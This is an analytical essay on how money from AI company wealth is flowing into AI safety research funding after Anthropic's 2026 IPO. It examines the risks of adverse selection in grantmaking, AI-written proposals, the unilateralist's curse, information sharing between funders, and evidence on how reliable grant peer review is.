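The argument has resumed because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now publicly traded. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Very little of the $81.3 billion raised went to potential donors. About 956 million of the shares were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so the company received most of the money and existing shareholders received roughly $2 billion.

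The sums promised to charity are far larger. The table gives their paper value and what had happened to them by early December. The Anthropic figures assume share prices between $83 and $95. They come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), which draws partly on estimates by TechCrunch and the Associated Press. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and the account of its recent grants comes from a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

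| Source of money | Paper value | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for payments |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic employees | $23 billion | Most employees' shares locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | Paid in shares, not cash |
| Pledge by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Not binding; shares locked up for as long as a year |
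| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | $1 billion approved in eight months, several hundred million dollars paid |

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the company's regulatory filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges' value also changes quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimated it at nearly $80 billion in October.

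Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in an offer that opened in February, although Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell another 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. It is unclear how much of this money has reached charities. Some may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

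Little of the money already committed pays for speculative safety research. Anthropic's commitments include $200 million for studying AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but on health, jobs and community programmes as well as AI risks. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 organisations that provide local services, arts and journalism.

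Forecasts of annual giving are much higher. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated the combined assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that they would give away 10% a year. The $40 billion covers every cause, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety.

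A promise of funding can change the applicant pool before any money moves, as it did in 2022, because people choose degrees and jobs according to what they expect funders to pay for. If share prices then fall, these people may again have to compete for less money than they expected. Some of FTX's grantees also had to return donations they had already received. Transformer cites the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman, who points out that a crash would not force charities to do this, because employees own their shares legitimately.

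### The renewed debate

*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, written before the listing, argues that effective altruists never settled what abundant money does to a community based on trust, and that the problems of 2022 did not end with the Future Fund. A sceptical commenter replied that the donors would probably hire their own staff and choose their own charities, as Moskovitz and Tallinn did, instead of giving through open applications.

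Early signs suggest the sceptic may be right about how the money will be distributed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, director of the research funder Wild Animal Initiative, said in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees. He thought his relationships with the advisers who plan donors' giving might matter more. He expected anyone who could find a newly rich donor's phone number to be "knocking down their door". If so, the main burden of applying will be the time it takes to get to know the right people. Researchers who already live near donors will need less time, whatever the merit of their work.

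Other commenters worried more about conflicts of interest than about cheats. Donors who hold shares in AI companies may prefer research that suits those companies, and researchers who want to halt AI development may see no point in asking them for money. Some organisations also refuse such donations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The new money could therefore attract an applicant pool that leans towards the donors' opinions, even if every applicant is honest and able. This would be hard to notice, because reviewers who share those opinions would see nothing wrong with the applicants.

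More money also means more work for a small number of reviewers. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they have to skim proposals, their judgements become noisier, and weaker researchers have more reason to apply. In the one relevant case, Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in a year and raised its grants from $40 million to over $140 million, and Hazell reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same. The funder was judging its own grants, mostly before anyone could know how the projects would turn out, but its estimate counts against the idea that good applicants had already run out.

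Money that arrives after applications close cannot attract opportunists to the current round, although it may encourage them to enter the next one. OpenAI's contribution to the British Alignment Project, for example, became public in February 2026, months after researchers had applied. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said the money would not change how the programme chose projects, but would pay for more of those that had passed.

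### When proposals cost almost nothing to write

A demanding application discourages people with little chance of winning and lets those who do apply reveal something about themselves. Economists call this second effect signalling, after Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. In that model, employers can infer ability from a degree even if students learn nothing useful, because less able people find it harder to get one.

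A proposal can work the same way. Suppose a strong researcher who has thought about a problem for years needs 10 hours to write a detailed, convincing plan, while a weak one needs 80 hours to write one that looks as good. If their time is worth $50 an hour, the plan costs the strong researcher $500 and the weak one $4,000. If a convincing plan adds $2,000 to an applicant's expected gain, only the strong researcher writes one, so reviewers can use it to tell the two apart. Once a language model cuts the work to an hour for both, the plan costs each of them $50, so both submit one and reviewers can no longer distinguish them by how well they write.

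Lowering the cost of applying can also attract better applicants. In the earlier example, the strong candidate with a company offer didn't apply because the application cost $3,000 and the expected gain was only $2,000. If software cuts the cost to $500, the candidate will apply as long as the chance of winning stays above 10%. Researchers who write poorly in English may also benefit, since reviewers no longer judge their ideas by their prose. The funder gets more good applicants but has a harder time identifying them.

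The best evidence on the loss of the signal comes from a job market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them with written applications. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications before tools such as ChatGPT appeared, but not afterwards.

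Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market in which workers of differing ability choose how much effort to put into applying. They used it to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth won them 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert observed the change in what employers would pay for, but these percentages depend on the model being right.

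Grant proposals may remain more useful than cover letters for judging applicants, because a proposal contains an idea that an expert can assess whoever or whatever wrote it. AI writing is a bigger problem for reviewers the more they rely on care and fluency as a substitute for understanding the idea. The problem is probably worse in speculative safety research, where reviewers often have no agreed standard for judging the idea. They are likely to depend more on reputation and personal recommendations, which would hurt the unknown researchers whom open applications are meant to find.

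A commenter in the renewed debate suggested asking applicants for "proof of novel work", such as a side project or an original analysis, to show that they had already done something useful on the problem that others had not. This would restore some of the effort that software has removed from applying, but a language model can also help write an analysis, and the requirement favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

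### Caps and application counts

In July 2025, the NIH responded to AI-written proposals by announcing that each lead investigator could submit no more than six applications per calendar year, starting with deadlines on or after 25 September. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. It explained that some investigators were submitting large numbers of proposals, possibly with the help of AI, and that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

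A cap makes applicants choose among their ideas without making them waste time. An investigator with 40 possible proposals and a limit of six a year will probably submit the most promising. But the NIH acknowledged that few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the rule affects a small minority. It doesn't stop a thousand new people from each sending one application, which is the more likely problem for a safety fund open to the public. The ban on AI-written text is also hard to enforce, because reviewers can't reliably tell a heavily edited AI draft from a person's own prose.

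Applications have risen sharply at some other research funders. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships attracted 17,058 applications in 2025, up about 65% from 10,360 in 2024. The ERC's grants for senior researchers attracted 3,329, up about 31% from 2,534. Language models probably contributed, but American science agencies were also cutting grants in 2025, which may have led more researchers to apply in Europe. The totals don't show how much of the rise came from language models or whether the additional applicants were weaker.

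AI safety funders have published even less. The Alignment Project's 800 applications came from a first round, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. None of the large safety funders appears to have published how many of its proposals AI helped to write, or whether the quality of its applicants has changed as funding has grown. The Long-Term Future Fund could offer the most useful comparison, since it took open applications before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its former managers could mix old and new proposals, remove the dates, and ask the same reviewers to score them all. The reviewers would need to score the ideas separately from the writing, or the newer proposals might look better only because AI had polished them.

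## What another funder's rejection reveals

Donors who are new to AI safety often choose among projects that established funders have already seen. Linch, who had evaluated applications for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) as a volunteer and occasional contractor, warned them about this in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). (Longtermist grants aim to improve the distant future, and many go to AI safety.) If a fairly well-known project still has no money, Linch argued, there is a good chance that other grantmakers have rejected it, sometimes for reasons they can't make public. The warning applies less to projects that a donor hears of through private contacts, because the people behind them are less likely to have applied elsewhere.

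### Refusals at the Long-Term Future Fund

Linch described nine cases, most from the LTFF, and changed some details to protect the applicants. Many of them later got money from another funder or a private donor.

Two applicants were academics from fields the fund's evaluators did not know. One proposed what the application called a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that people there commonly worked on the question. The other wanted to re-examine AI safety from a discipline that rarely contributes to it. An acquaintance in the same general area did not know the applicant's specialty but thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour.

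Another application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from people in the community. Linch and several colleagues read it carefully, talked it over, and still could not tell how the work differed from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A donor who funded it might have sped up the development they were worried about.

The LTFF had funded some applicants before. One had delivered no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. Others had delivered work that the fund considered mediocre. Linch thought this might be the most common reason for refusal on the list.

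Other cases concerned the applicant's competence or integrity. Another funder had already rejected one project, and when Linch asked why, it described serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence in a sensitive field. In another case, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and Linch investigated and found enough to decide against the grant. Linch gave plagiarism, faked data, mistreatment of colleagues and broken contracts as examples of disqualifying evidence.

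Caution was sometimes a mistake. Linch had minor worries about one applicant's history and began to look into them, but another funder paid for the project first, apparently without making the same checks. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true.

In the last case, several donors told one of the LTFF's managers that they had funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would do so and they could pay faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of these projects, and the manager doubted that some of the others would have met its bar.

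Linch chose these cases partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm, so they are not a representative sample. Linch says most refusals happen because the expected results do not justify the cost. But the cases do show that a second funder is likely to miss problems that do not appear in the proposal. Anyone can read and judge a mediocre published paper, but even a careful reading of a proposal will not reveal that its author delivered nothing on a private grant or that specialists consider the idea old.

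### How much a refusal should count

Suppose 30% of projects are good, and a funder, A, accepts 70% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 projects, A funds 210 of the 300 good ones and 70 of the 700 bad ones, so 75% of its grants go to good projects. It rejects the other 90 good projects and 630 bad ones, so a project it rejects has a 12.5% chance (90/720) of being good.

Suppose a second funder, B, is exactly as skilled as A but sees only the projects that A refused. B accepts 70% of the 90 good ones and 10% of the 630 bad ones, which is 63 of each, so only half of its grants go to good projects. If a third funder of equal skill chose from what both A and B refused, at best 25% of its grants would go to good projects. Each funder would look like a worse judge than the one before, although they differ only in the order in which they saw the applications.

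Lack of funding is weaker evidence against a project than a refusal. Suppose only half of the 1,000 projects reached A. A never saw the other 500, of which 150 are good, and it refused 360 of those it saw, of which 45 are good. An unfunded project then has a 195/860, or about 23%, chance of being good. Neel Nanda made a similar argument on Manifund when he wrote that other funders had missed the fellowship he was supporting.

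A refusal is also weaker evidence against a project if A was short of money. Suppose A can afford to accept only 20% of good projects and 3% of bad ones. It then refuses 240 good projects and 679 bad ones, so a refused project has about a 26% chance of being good, close to the original 30%. If A had run out of money and refused everybody, its refusals would carry no information.

In a comment on Linch's post, Niki Kotsenko listed four causes of rejection: a bad applicant, a bad proposal, a poor fit with the funder's interests, and a lack of money. If most rejections are due to bad applicants, the next funder should take an earlier rejection very seriously. But an applicant with a bad proposal has probably improved it since, and one who was a poor fit for the last funder may suit the next one better. Kotsenko asked how common each cause was, and nobody in the discussion gave figures. Linch's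 account suggests that new grantmakers can seldom tell which cause applied, or even whether anyone has looked at the project.

### When one willing funder is enough

A project needs only one funder to say yes. This creates a problem that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes for any group whose members can each act alone. In the model, everyone wants to do what is best for the world, but each person's estimate of a project's value contains random error. If the project is harmful, the person with the most optimistic error decides whether it happens.

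If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving a bad project, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five funders each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a bad project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This can happen even if none of them is careless, biased or selfish.

Having many funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each of the five accepts a good project 70% of the time, the chance that all five reject it is only 0.2%. The table compares this with stricter rules, under which a project goes ahead only if several of the five approve it. The last column covers good but strange projects, which I assume each funder approves only 20% of the time.

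| Approval needed | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Good but strange projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 41% | 67% |
| At least two of five | 97% | 8% | 26% |
| At least three of five | 84% | 1% | 6% |

Requiring approval from two of the five funders does better than relying on a single funder in every column, although it takes five times as much reviewing. A majority vote eliminates nearly all the bad projects but also nearly all the strange ones, which is a serious drawback for a field that hopes to find outliers among ideas that most experts dislike.

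Whether the strange projects are worth the extra bad ones depends on how much harm the bad ones do. If 30 of 100 projects are good, letting any one of five funders approve a project, instead of relying on a single funder, adds about 9 good grants and 22 bad ones. If bad projects only waste their money, the extra grants are worthwhile as long as a good project is worth at least three and a half times its cost. If a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good, five funders do worse than one. In the comments on Linch's post, Jeff Kaufman and Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, disagreed about how much weight such harm deserves.

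Bostrom and colleagues proposed that funders share their evidence and reasoning, defer to a vote or to one chosen member, or each set a higher standard for funding. The third remedy requires no communication. A funder's decision changes the outcome only if nobody else would pay, so it should judge each project as though everyone else had refused. If a project looks good to one of the five funders in the example, the chance that it really is good is 75% based on that funder's review alone, but less than 4% if the other four have all reviewed it and refused.

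*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that this reasoning undermines itself if everybody follows it. If all five funders refuse because they assume the others have found a fault, their refusals are not evidence of a fault, and each has reason to trust its own opinion. In the post's model, the stable result is that each funder approves only some of the projects it likes. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each would act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. As the group grows, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action levels off at about 42%, whereas it approaches certainty if people always act on their impressions. But a good action then fails to happen about 19% of the time, and a majority vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

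### The case for funders who disagree

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to be evidence against their view, because much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its criticism. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction, though that would not make the bias useful today.

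*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) better explains where the problem matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials can catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs likewise benefit society by backing ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most fail. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where there are no such safeguards, especially with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups.

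By this standard, an unpopular theorist is a good choice for an independent funder, but a project that could spread dangerous knowledge needs a second opinion. If a theorem about deceptive models is mistaken, other researchers can find the error or ignore the paper, but nobody can take back a published method that makes AI systems much more capable.

Linch also saw advantages in having many funders. They can hold different worldviews, draw on different networks and compete to answer applicants quickly. Researchers may also criticise a funder more freely if it isn't the only one. Grantmakers who coordinate closely are likely to make the same mistakes, so unusual projects have a better chance if funders judge independently.

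Funders with separate names may share judges. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund for community infrastructure had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and the organisations were trying to separate. Some overlap persists in 2026. Several former LTFF managers planned to continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and on a new platform, Lightcone Commons. Manifund lists the head of the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, among Lightcone Commons' evaluators.

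In the earlier example, two independent refusals reduce the chance that a project is good from 30% to about 4.5%. If the same person made both decisions, or if B refused only because A had, the chance is still 12.5%. A donor who treats the two refusals as independent will be far too pessimistic. If that donor also refuses, the next one sees three refusals, all based on a single review. This is an information cascade, and it can leave a good project unfunded because of one mistaken review.

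Michael Dickens suggested in the comments that funders should defer more in fields where most people do their own checking than in fields where most people defer. He thought grantmaking within effective altruism might belong to the first group and venture capital to the second. This is hard to apply because an outsider can't tell from a rejection whether the funder did its own checking or deferred to others.

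### What to tell other funders, and what to tell applicants

Funders could avoid much of this guesswork by explaining their refusals to each other. Linch gave reasons for not explaining them in public: some of the information is confidential, writing it up takes time, and a public explanation can look like an attack on someone with less power. It could also start a cascade, and fear of public criticism might deter promising applicants.

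Scott Alexander, who runs the ACX Grants programme, asked why grantmakers could not use a private channel to ask each other's opinions of named applicants. Linch replied that several funders were working on something similar. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds said that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had exchanged information semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection and the sensitivity of the material made this hard for most applications.

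A commenter called Yellow objected that the reasons against publishing criticism were also reasons against circulating it privately. In a private channel, the applicant cannot answer a false claim and may never learn of it. Yellow thought that funders should publicly report proven plagiarism or faked data, but that each funder should judge rigour and originality for itself. Only a few cases in between, such as an applicant who had failed to deliver several times, seemed to justify a private warning.

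Linch and another commenter, Tiresias, then tried to say exactly what one funder should tell another. They agreed that a funder should not pass on the bare fact that a proposal had missed its bar, and that it should share well-founded concerns about character. They disagreed about two other matters:

- Tiresias would share a funder's opinion that an applicant had performed poorly on an earlier grant. Linch would do so only if the results were private, because other funders can read public work for themselves.
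- Tiresias would not pass on an outside expert's low opinion of an applicant, and wanted each funder to find its own experts. Linch would pass it on if the next funder did not know the field, because that funder might never think to ask.

Linch would also withhold anything an applicant had said in confidence, such as that a family tragedy had interrupted a project. I find Linch's version more convincing on expert opinion, because the first academic's proposal would have fooled most funders who lacked the right contact. Yellow's objection is still reasonable in the case of the second academic, whose critic did not know the specialty. A funder that passes on such an opinion should also state the limits of the critic's knowledge, or people will come to treat a casual remark as a fact about the applicant.

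Another commenter, weeatquince, was uncomfortable with funders telling each other what they would not tell the applicant. An applicant who knows why a proposal failed can correct mistakes, improve the project and give the next funder an honest account. Linch was a bit sad that the LTFF usually did not give applicants that much detail, and would have liked it to give more with about three times the capacity to evaluate grants. Until then, the fund had more urgent uses for its evaluators' time, such as answering applicants faster. *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes* proposed that funders who could not comment on each proposal share statistics with applicants instead, which would take less time.

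Some people wanted much more openness. Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could write but anyone could read, and said he would be happy to share 97% of his thoughts with everyone, including applicants. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, had heard funders argue that something was probably wrong with any project that fell within the LTFF's remit but that the LTFF had not funded. If the LTFF had not funded a project only because it could not find an expert to assess it, a public note saying so would help the applicant.

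One participant in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* had the opposite worry. They trusted Open Philanthropy and other established funders more than an open system of analysis to catch very harmful projects, and preferred some false alarms to the risk of funding something dangerous. That is reasonable for projects that could do great harm, but it does not justify secrecy when a funder turns down a project for lack of money.

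### Who pays for checking

Asking other funders takes time even if everyone is willing to answer. Chen estimated that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or another fund, Lightspeed Grants, on only 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it did not want to bother them too often. A funder that works in rounds can send one list of 40 names, but one that accepts applications all year has to ask about each applicant separately. The funder also has to wait for the slowest person to reply. Chen thought checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but that for smaller ones they could take too much of grantmakers' time.

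Sharing also weakens each funder's reason to investigate, which Kotsenko compared to a result in economics. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if share prices reflected everything informed traders knew, nobody could profit from paying for research. Traders would then stop doing research, and prices would no longer contain the information. In their model, prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, which leaves those traders enough profit to cover their costs.

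Suppose five funders are each considering a $50,000 grant to the same organisation. A thorough check costs $2,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a reason to refuse, so it saves each funder $5,000 on average. A funder acting alone would pay for the check, but if all five share their findings, each would rather somebody else checked. If they make no agreement and each checks just often enough that none can gain by checking more or less, each will check about 20% of the time. There is then a 32% chance that nobody checks, even though one check would save the group $25,000 on average. With only two funders, the chance would be 16%.

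The donors who assumed that the LTFF would fund a project were free riding in this way, and several of them ended up funding projects that it had refused. Funders can avoid the problem by agreeing on who will investigate each project, or by paying someone to do it.

### Sharing in practice in 2026

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) introduced a platform that does both to some extent. Funders on it can read the same applications, including live ones imported from the LTFF, Manifund and a newer site called grantmaking.ai. They can follow the recommendations of paid evaluators or choose projects themselves. When several funders want to support the same project, software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets. Manifund reports that the platform was expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, but as of 1 November it had published no results.

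Because these funders see the applications at the same time, none of them has to choose only from what the others have refused. All participating funders and evaluators can see evaluators' rankings by default, and evaluators can restrict who reads their written assessments if these contain sensitive information. Sharing opinions this way makes it easier to learn why someone dislikes a project, but also easier to copy them. The platform would lose much of its value if evaluators based their opinions on each other's.

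Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so they earn something for their research even though others can read it. Because the fee depends on attracting money, an evaluator whose warning stops somebody else's bad grant earns nothing directly, although funders may trust that evaluator with more money afterwards.

No participant on the platform can block another's grant, so the unilateralist's curse still applies. Funders can also give individuals budgets to make grants immediately and without anyone else's agreement. If the next round supports the same project, the first money allocated to it refills that person's budget. Someone who funds projects that nobody else wants to fund will run out of money unless a donor chooses to replace it. This discourages eccentric grants without forbidding them, but the person loses the budget only after making the grant, which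 is too late to prevent any harm it does.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried something closer to a collective decision. In 2026 it invited nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFF staff say that the panel cannot approve or veto grants and that earlier messages wrongly suggested it could. A funder that learns of several negative opinions can still make the grant, but it does so knowing what those peers think.

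Evaluators who share a system still have little time for each application. An evaluator who had served in four SFF rounds wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had more than 200 applications, and that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the whole process, which is at most nine minutes per application. This evaluator spent more time than required and still felt rushed. Under such pressure, people are likely to rely on whatever verdict is already available. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, which should produce fewer but better-informed opinions.

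The site grantmaking.ai has gone furthest towards publishing its decisions. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described a public database where applicants could record how much money they had left and where else they had applied. Brooks had not decided how to handle negative comments, which could harm people, but was considering showing them only to verified funders.

The site's first round distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. According to Manifund's summary, reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 143 did not pass screening. At least 58 projects therefore had a reviewer's endorsement but received nothing from the round. A donor who saw only the list of winners could not tell these projects from the 143 that failed screening, though some of the endorsed projects might have been funded if the round had had a larger budget.

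## How accurately reviewers pick research projects

Shared platforms help donors only if the reviewers who use them can tell strong projects from weak ones. This is unusually hard for speculative research because a few outliers produce most of the value, so a reviewer can judge nearly every proposal correctly and still miss those few.

### Why most accepted projects are ordinary

Suppose 1,000 researchers apply to a fund and 10 of their projects would be outliers. A good reviewer who accepts 80% of the outliers and only 10% of the other 990 projects will fund 8 outliers and 99 ordinary projects. About 93% of the grants go to ordinary projects because there are so many more of them in the applicant pool. The reviewer still does better than chance, since 107 grants chosen at random would include only about one outlier.

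A more accurate reviewer could still fund mostly ordinary projects. If the reviewer accepted only 5% of the ordinary projects, outliers would make up 14% of the grants. For half the grants to go to outliers, the reviewer would have to reject more than 99% of the ordinary projects while still accepting 80% of the outliers.

A low base rate, meaning a small share of outliers among the applicants, also makes it hard to tell a reviewer's skill from luck. Over 23 grants, the good reviewer in this example has a 17% chance of picking no outliers, while someone choosing at random has a 21% chance of picking at least one.

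How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much an outlier is worth. Suppose every grant costs $50,000 and ordinary projects do neither good nor harm. A stricter reviewer accepts 5 outliers (half of them) and about 20 ordinary projects (2%). The table shows the value of the outliers each reviewer funds, minus the cost of all that reviewer's grants.

| Value of each outlier | Strict reviewer (25 grants) | Lenient reviewer (107 grants) |
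|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3.75 million | $2.65 million |
| $10 million | $48.75 million | $74.65 million |
| $100 million | $498.75 million | $794.65 million |

A false positive costs $50,000 regardless of how much the best projects are worth, but a false negative costs more as their value rises. If an outlier is worth $10 million, missing it costs as much as funding 199 ordinary projects. The lenient reviewer does better once an outlier is worth more than about $1.4 million.

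A fund can be lenient only if it has enough money to support the extra projects. A fund with money for 25 grants can't accept 107 projects, so every ordinary project it accepts displaces one that might have been an outlier. Its reviewers have to rank the best proposals correctly, which is harder than rejecting the obviously flawed ones.

### Do review scores predict results?

The largest body of evidence comes from the NIH, whose panels give proposals percentile scores, where lower is better. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants scored by the same panel in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building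 on the research. The gap was widest for papers among the most-cited 0.1%, of which the grants with worse scores produced 22% fewer.

Lars Lefgren, an economist at Brigham Young University, said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that the results suggest reviewers "do on average have a clue". Reviewers also seem to reward more than past publications, since the difference in citations fell only from about 20% to about 15% when Li and Agha controlled for applicants' publication records.

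Based on this study, Azoulay and Li (2022) suggest in *Scientific Grant Funding* that an agency could use publication counts and similar measures for a first cut and save its experts for the finalists, since experts' judgement adds most among the top-scoring proposals. That might suit an agency whose applicants already run laboratories, but a fund that wants newcomers would lose many of them before an expert read their proposals.

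Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They objected that Li and Agha had included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

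The two findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' linear fit, each extra percentile point was associated with about 10 fewer citations, so grants at the 1st percentile would average roughly 180 more than grants at the 20th. That is a large difference, since half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations in total. But results vary so much among grants with the same score that the score poorly predicts how many citations any one grant will receive. The 1% figure also probably understates reviewers' skill, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of each award. Scores like these are therefore very useful to an agency with thousands of grants but of little use to a small fund choosing between two good proposals.

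Scores of 2 or better did stand out in the reanalysis, but scores between 3 and 20 were a poor guide. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, an essay on science funding, describes a "messy middle" between obviously great proposals and those that obviously are not. That middle is presumably wider in speculative research than in medicine.

Neither study of NIH scores shows what the rejected projects would have achieved. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the agency was systematically rejecting high-potential work, because better scores went with more influential research among the grants it made. But scores could predict citations among funded grants just as well even if panels gave poor scores to every strange idea, because those ideas would never enter the data.

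Cases in which officials overrode their reviewers give some evidence about how rejected projects would have done, but the evidence is mixed. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's study had scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores suggested, so the officials who made the exceptions may have seen merits that the panels missed. Azoulay and Li also describe a 2020 study by Ginther and Heggeness, who followed applicants for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship. Those who received it despite scoring below the cut-off later won less research funding than those who scored above the cut-off and were passed over. This suggests that the panel judged the applicants better than the officials did, although the reviewers who awarded the later funding may have shared the panel's preferences.

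Citations are also an imperfect measure of what a safety funder wants, because they reflect attention from other researchers. A proof that some approach to controlling AI cannot work might save years of effort but receive few citations.

### How far reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the same application. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research, in which case a score can't reveal much about the proposal.

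Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report figures from the same project on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels. Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them, so a committee's unanimity doesn't prove that another committee would have decided the same way.

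The experiment was a hard test of whether reviewers agree, because the NIH had eventually funded all of the applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, some were funded immediately and the others after revision. Reviewers would surely have agreed more if the set had included some hopeless proposals.

A far larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), did not select applications in this way. It collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, including the research council whose grades Adda and Ottaviani used. Differences between applications explained only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this share, known as reliability, to between 50% and 65%. To reach 75%, which researchers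 commonly call good, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

At the research council, the average score was about 5 out of 7 and a single review had a reliability of 23%. If one reviewer gives a proposal 7, the best estimate of what a very large panel would give it is only about 5.5, because most of the difference from the average is probably noise. If the usual three or four reviewers give it an average of 7, the estimate rises to about 6. A small safety fund where one person reads most of a proposal is closer to the single-reviewer case.

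Correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity would have reduced disagreement in the Norwegian data by only about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement concerned particular applications. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) does, however, quote a member of Pier's team who was surprised that reviewers were internally consistent but turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores.

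Specialists disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Reviewers responsible for studying an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received harder applications.

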